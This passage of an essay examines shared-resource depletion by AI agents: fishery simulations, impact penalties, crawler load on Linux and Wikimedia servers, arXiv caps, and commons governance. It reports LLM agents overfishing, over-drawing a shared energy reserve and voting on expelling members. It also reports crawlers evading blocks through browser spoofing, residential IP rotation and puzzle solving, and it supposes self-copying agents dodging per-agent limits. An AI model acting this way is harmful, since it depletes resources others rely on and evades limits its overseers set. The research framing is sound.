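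The proviso gives an agent a test that requires no owner. Someone who drinks from a river leaves as good a drink for the next person, so nobody has grounds to object. The test becomes very strict when a resource is scarce, a problem Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Suppose Zoe is the first person to find no land left to claim. Whoever took the last plot failed to leave enough for her, so that claim was invalid. The claim before it was also invalid, because it left only one plot, which the next person could not take without breaking the rule. The same reasoning invalidates every earlier claim, back to the first.

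Nozick therefore preferred a weaker version, under which people may take a thing if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed open to all. This permits much private ownership, but it doesn't let someone who controls the only water hole left in a desert charge whatever they like. It also needs a baseline and, as with other baselines, it is hard to say what would have happened otherwise.

Using a resource that regrows can satisfy even the strict version of the proviso. If a boat takes only as many fish as the sea will replace, the next boat finds as many as before. The proviso then limits the total catch but doesn't divide it among the boats. Any use of oil leaves less for later generations, so the strict version would forbid using it at all.

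### Five agents and one lake

Suppose five agents fish in a lake that nobody owns. The stock starts at 100 tons. After each round's harvest, whatever remains doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If the agents together try to catch more than is left, they split it equally and the fishing ends.

If each agent takes 10 tons, together they take 50 and leave 50, which grows back to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. The table shows what happens when they take more, and when one of them never takes any.

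| Who fishes | Stock at start of round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total catch per fisher over 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five take 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Five take 12 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| Four take 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 144 |
| Five take 15 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Four take 15 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

At 12 tons each, the stock collapses in the third round, but it would have survived if any one agent had abstained. An impact penalty that compares the actual lake with the lake as it would be without a given agent's fishing therefore attributes the whole loss to each of the five agents, so the loss is counted five times.

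When the five agents each take 15 tons a round, the stock collapses in the second round. If one agent had abstained, it would have collapsed in the third. The lake is empty from the fourth round on in both cases, so each agent's penalty covers only the brief delay that its abstaining would have caused. The measure penalizes none of them for the lasting loss, although together they caused it. It does work on an unowned lake when only one agent fishes there. An agent that took 75 tons a round alone would receive the full penalty, because the lake would have stayed full without it.

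Tests of harm that compare the outcome with what would have happened "but for" the agent's action fail in the same way. Richens and colleagues propose one such formula. With not fishing as the default, when everyone takes 12 tons, one agent's fishing reduces every other agent's total from 144 to 32, a harm of 112. When everyone takes 15, it reduces each total from 40 to 25, a harm of 15. The agents fish harder and end up with less, yet the formula attributes much less harm to each of them. Changing the default to a fair catch of 10 tons doesn't protect the lake either, since the other four would still take 60.

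The fuller definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use can give a better verdict. It lets us hold fixed the fact that the other agents caught nothing after the second round. If we then remove one agent's fishing, the remaining fish breed undisturbed and the stock recovers, so that agent counts as a cause of the collapse. This reasoning is odd, though, since the others caught nothing only because the lake was empty.

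Lawyers have a more direct solution. A later edition of the Restatement describes three people who carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and the car rolls over the edge. Any two of them would have been enough to move it, so no one person's weight was necessary, but the Restatement treats all three as causes. The lake at 15 tons is the same kind of case, since any four of the agents would have emptied it. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), salt water from two companies' pipelines ran into a private lake and killed the fish. The Texas Supreme Court held that the owner could claim the whole loss from either company, because nobody could tell which fish each company had killed.

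A designer could also divide the loss with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. For each order in which the agents could join the fishery one at a time, this method assigns the whole loss to the agent whose arrival causes the lake to collapse. It then averages the results over all possible orders. At 12 tons each, the fifth agent to arrive causes the collapse, and at 15 tons each, the fourth does. Each agent is equally likely to be in that position, so each is assigned a fifth of the loss in both cases. The calculation requires a good model of what every other agent is doing, which a boat at sea may not have.

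Even when causation is settled, somebody needs a legal claim. The owner in *Landers* had one because the lake was private. On open water, a fisher who loses out to rivals usually has no claim, like the baker who lost customers. American courts have made some exceptions, as in *Union Oil Co. v. Oppen* (1974), which allowed commercial fishers to claim for losses from an oil spill off California even though they didn't own the fish.

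### Language models at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts language models in charge of a nearly identical lake in a simulation called GovSim. The stock and its doubling are the same, and there are five fishers, all running on one model. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. A run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

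The instructions encouraged neither greed nor restraint. Of the fifteen models tested, GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 percent). Claude 3 Opus sustained it in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while most of the others emptied it in the first month or two. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the better models from communicating, overuse rose by 22 percent. When they added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit to an established group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3 percent.

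Those models are now old, and some of their failures came from bad arithmetic. When asked to choose a catch by themselves, they picked a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery and added newer models. One of these, DeepSeek-V3, kept the fish population from collapsing in every run.

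Some runs mixed models. GPT-4o-mini always emptied the lake in the first month when it fished only with copies of itself. A group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent always lasted the year, because the DeepSeek agents persuaded the GPT-4o-mini agent to fish less after its first large catch and reduced their own catches when necessary. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three, the lake was empty after a month. Restraint by some agents can make up for overfishing by others, as it does at 12 tons each, but not when too many agents overfish.

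The way researchers describe the problem also affects how models behave. In another version, the agents share a house where rubbish piles up and must spend effort removing it. The arithmetic is the same as in the fishery, but GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models, which had all emptied the lake within two months, kept the house habitable for the full year. A good score in one simulation is therefore weak evidence about how a model will treat a different resource.

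More recent models have not solved the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 tons a round to survive, well below the sustainable 10, but the group got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 52.5 percent of runs. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents drew on a shared energy reserve. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity running, but no instructions to preserve the reserve. The paper's subtitle calls the result "self-defeating over-appropriation".

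### Crawlers and a crowded preprint server

Some public websites already have this problem. The developers of the Linux operating system publish their code at git.kernel.org, where anyone can copy the complete history with one command, but AI crawlers, programs that collect material for training models, mostly request it page by page. The site holds 922 near-identical versions of a history with 1.48 million changes, so a crawler that follows every link fetches the same change hundreds of times. In *Creepy crawlies*, Ryabitsev (2026) counts about six million requests a day for individual changes and estimates that only about 2 percent of the site's traffic is legitimate. Preparing pages for crawlers fully occupies 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores.

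The site's owners have tried to refuse the crawlers access. When they blocked crawlers that identified themselves, the crawlers began to pose as ordinary browsers. When they blocked the crawlers' network addresses, the requests began to come from millions of home and mobile connections, each of which sent only four or five. They then made every visitor's computer solve a small puzzle, which worked for a few months until the crawlers started solving it. A harder puzzle worked for a few more months but made visitors' phones uncomfortably warm. Ryabitsev is now switching off features that legitimate users also want.

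Unlike the open sea, these servers have owners. But the owners keep them open to everyone, so their capacity works like a commons, a resource that many can share and that overuse can deplete. Nobody would notice five requests from one visitor. If there are many crawlers, the servers would be almost as busy without any one of them, so a penalty for the difference that one crawler makes would again be small.

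Wikipedia's volunteers and hosts face similar demands. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) describe a sharp rise since early 2024 in demand for the projects' content, especially their 144 million images, videos and other files. According to *Mining the commons*, the bandwidth used for downloading multimedia rose by 50 percent, and scraper bots accounted for 65 percent of the most resource-intensive traffic. According to slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, crawlers also visit its bug tracker and code review site.

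The time of staff and volunteer moderators is the scarce resource at arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before publication. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its tools. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

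One month is too short to judge the cap, since submissions might have risen further without it. But a limit on each user doesn't limit the total. At the lake, five agents can safely take 10 tons each, but a sixth raises the total to 60 tons, which empties the lake in the third round. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get around the cap, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Four co-authors could submit eight papers a month by taking turns. An agent that can copy itself could avoid a per-agent limit even more easily.

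### Giving the lake an owner

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people with free access to a shared resource will ruin it, because each gains the full benefit of taking more and bears only part of the harm. In the lake, this incentive is strong even when the stock is low and each ton left in the water becomes two by the next round. A single owner would get both tons, but one of five agents sharing the next harvest equally can expect only 0.4 tons, so it does better to take the ton now.

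The economist Harold Demsetz made a case for assigning property rights in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967). He argued that such rights emerge when the gains from controlling a resource exceed the cost of enforcing control. His main example was beaver hunting in what is now eastern Canada, where he thought the fur trade had made the animals valuable enough for families to mark out their own hunting grounds. He also argued that private ownership of land benefits people not yet born, because buyers will pay more for land in good condition, which gives the owner a reason to maintain it.

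That protection depends on how fast the resource grows. If a whale population worth \$100 million grows by 2 percent a year, its owner can harvest \$2 million annually. An agent that maximized the owner's income would instead kill all the whales and invest the proceeds at 5 percent, which would bring in \$5 million a year.

Rights can also be divided among several owners. A government could issue five permits for 10 tons each and let the agents trade them. An agent that wanted 15 tons would have to buy 5 from another, and the total would stay at 50. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing and it was clear who held each right, people would trade until each right belonged to whoever valued it most, regardless of who held it first. One of his examples was a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. If running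 the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could pay the doctor to accept the noise.

Coase also stressed that bargaining takes time and money, often too much for a deal to be worthwhile. Even when it takes little of either, it can fail if owners hold out, as with the cable across ten gardens.

Permits restore the consent rule, because an agent that wants more fish now has someone to ask. But consent can't justify the first allocation, since nobody had the authority to consent to it. Whoever issues the permits decides who gets rich, and people who used the lake before may get nothing. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) argues that the real tragedy of England's common lands was that they "were stolen", not that they collapsed. Wikimedia's recent paid-access agreements with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others raise the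 same concern. *Mining the commons* accepts that the agreements can be seen as recovering costs, but finds them "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the fencing-off of shared land for private profit.

### Rules that the users make

People who share a resource can also manage it themselves, without a private owner or a government in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests and fisheries for generations. In Alanya, Turkey, licensed fishers listed the local fishing spots, drew lots for them each September and then moved one spot along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Fishers who found someone else at a good spot on their day would object at once, so they largely enforced the rule themselves.

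Ostrom identified eight features common to the lasting arrangements. They clearly define who may use the resource, and their rules suit local conditions. Most users can help change the rules. The monitors are users or answer to them, penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organize, and large systems are built from smaller ones.

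Several of these fail with the crawlers. Ryabitsev can't tell who is using the servers, so he can't monitor crawlers or punish repeat offenders. The arXiv cap is easier to enforce because submitters have accounts, but it applies to individuals, and the work often comes from groups. For AI agents, the first requirement would probably be a lasting identity that an operator can't multiply at will.

Rehm's experiment tested whether agents can write such rules for themselves. The agents proposed laws as short computer programs, saw a preview of each law's effects and voted. When fish were plentiful, this self-government raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 52.5 to 75.0 percent, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for testing several outcomes. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share was 2.5 percent with self-government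 and zero without it.

The votes in the scarce version also cast doubt on whether collective consent can settle hard cases. The agents often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could live, then voted the proposal down. In a controlled test, one expulsion law won approval 8 percent of the time when the preview named the member who would go, and 55 percent when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effects. Showing voters the law's full text didn't close the gap. Starting the group with a reserve of 100 units raised the rate to 27.5 percent, mostly with all five members still in the group, and in that respect it worked better than expulsion.

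Whether a shared resource survives also seems to depend on who holds power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four equal agents kept a shared fund near its maximum, while unequal power led to earlier and more frequent collapse. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gave groups a leader. In one set of runs, the resource always survived under a leader with a fixed prosocial character and never under one with a fixed competitive character. Under elected leaders, it survived in 93 percent of runs in that set, but in only 40 percent in another.

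### What if everyone did that?

Where no owner or council has set a limit, an agent can still ask what would happen if everyone in its position did the same. If $r(a, a, \ldots, a)$ is what one agent receives when all of them take $a$ tons, the rule is to choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ r(a, a, \ldots, a)$$

Over 12 rounds, each of the five agents would receive 120 tons if all of them caught 10 tons per round, 32 if they caught 12, and 25 if they caught 15, so the rule selects 10. Taking 15 is wrong on this test even if the other four agents already do so and the fish stock will collapse anyway. The inaction baseline and the but-for test would not classify it as wrong in that case.

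People seem to reason this way. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked participants about a fisher who starts using a more powerful hook. One person using the hook does no damage, but the fish will die out if many people use it. Participants judged the fisher more harshly when many others wanted to use the hook than when few did, although the actual consequences were the same. Children made similar judgments.

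Considering how many people are interested keeps the test from forbidding harmless actions. A library would be unusable if everyone in town visited at noon, but going there at noon is fine because most people don't want to. Likewise, if only three agents want to fish, they can take 15 tons each, since the total of 45 is below the sustainable 50. An agent must therefore estimate how many others want to do the same, and it has an incentive to guess low. It could also describe its action too narrowly, for instance by asking what would happen if every boat with its serial number took 15 tons.

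Piatti and colleagues tried the idea by adding one sentence to each agent's memory. It warned that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Leaving out cases that had already reached the maximum, this lengthened survival by an average of four months. Curvo and colleagues found a similar effect in the fishery:

| Model | Survival rate without the sentence | With the sentence |
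|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% |

The sentence also included the sustainable catch, which many of the agents could not work out. The improvement may have come more from that number than from moral reasoning. A fairer test would give one group only the number and another only the question "What if everybody did that?"

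In *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), agents learn by estimating the value of each possible catch as if every agent chose it, and they update an estimate only when all of them do choose the same catch. In a version of the GovSim fishery scaled to the number of agents, groups of 5 and of 200 both kept fish in the lake for 12 months and caught 120 tons per agent. Agents that learned only from their own rewards emptied the lake in the first month. At one setting, five agents rewarded for the team's average catch did nearly as well, averaging 113 tons each, but some took far more than others.

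To learn this, the agents had to agree beforehand on a common source of random numbers, so that they all tried the same catch at the same time. Without it, five agents kept fish in the lake for 5.4 months on average, and 200 agents emptied it in the first month. The method also assumes that the agents face the same choices and value the results equally, which is rarely true of, say, a subsistence fisher's boat and a trawler.

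It fits best when the agents are copies of one system. If a company runs all five boats, it sets the catch for all of them, so "everyone does the same" describes what will happen. The company can also fix the impact penalty by comparing the actual lake with one in which none of its boats fishes. The unfished lake stays full, so if each boat takes 15 tons, the penalty counts the whole loss.

If the boats belong to five different companies, an agent that limits itself to 10 tons may only leave more for the others. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their agents neither detect nor punish an agent that takes more than its share. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when agents from different organizations share a reservoir, a power line or a pool of software credits, a restrained agent is "quickly out-extracted" by others. It concludes that the system they share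 must enforce the limits.
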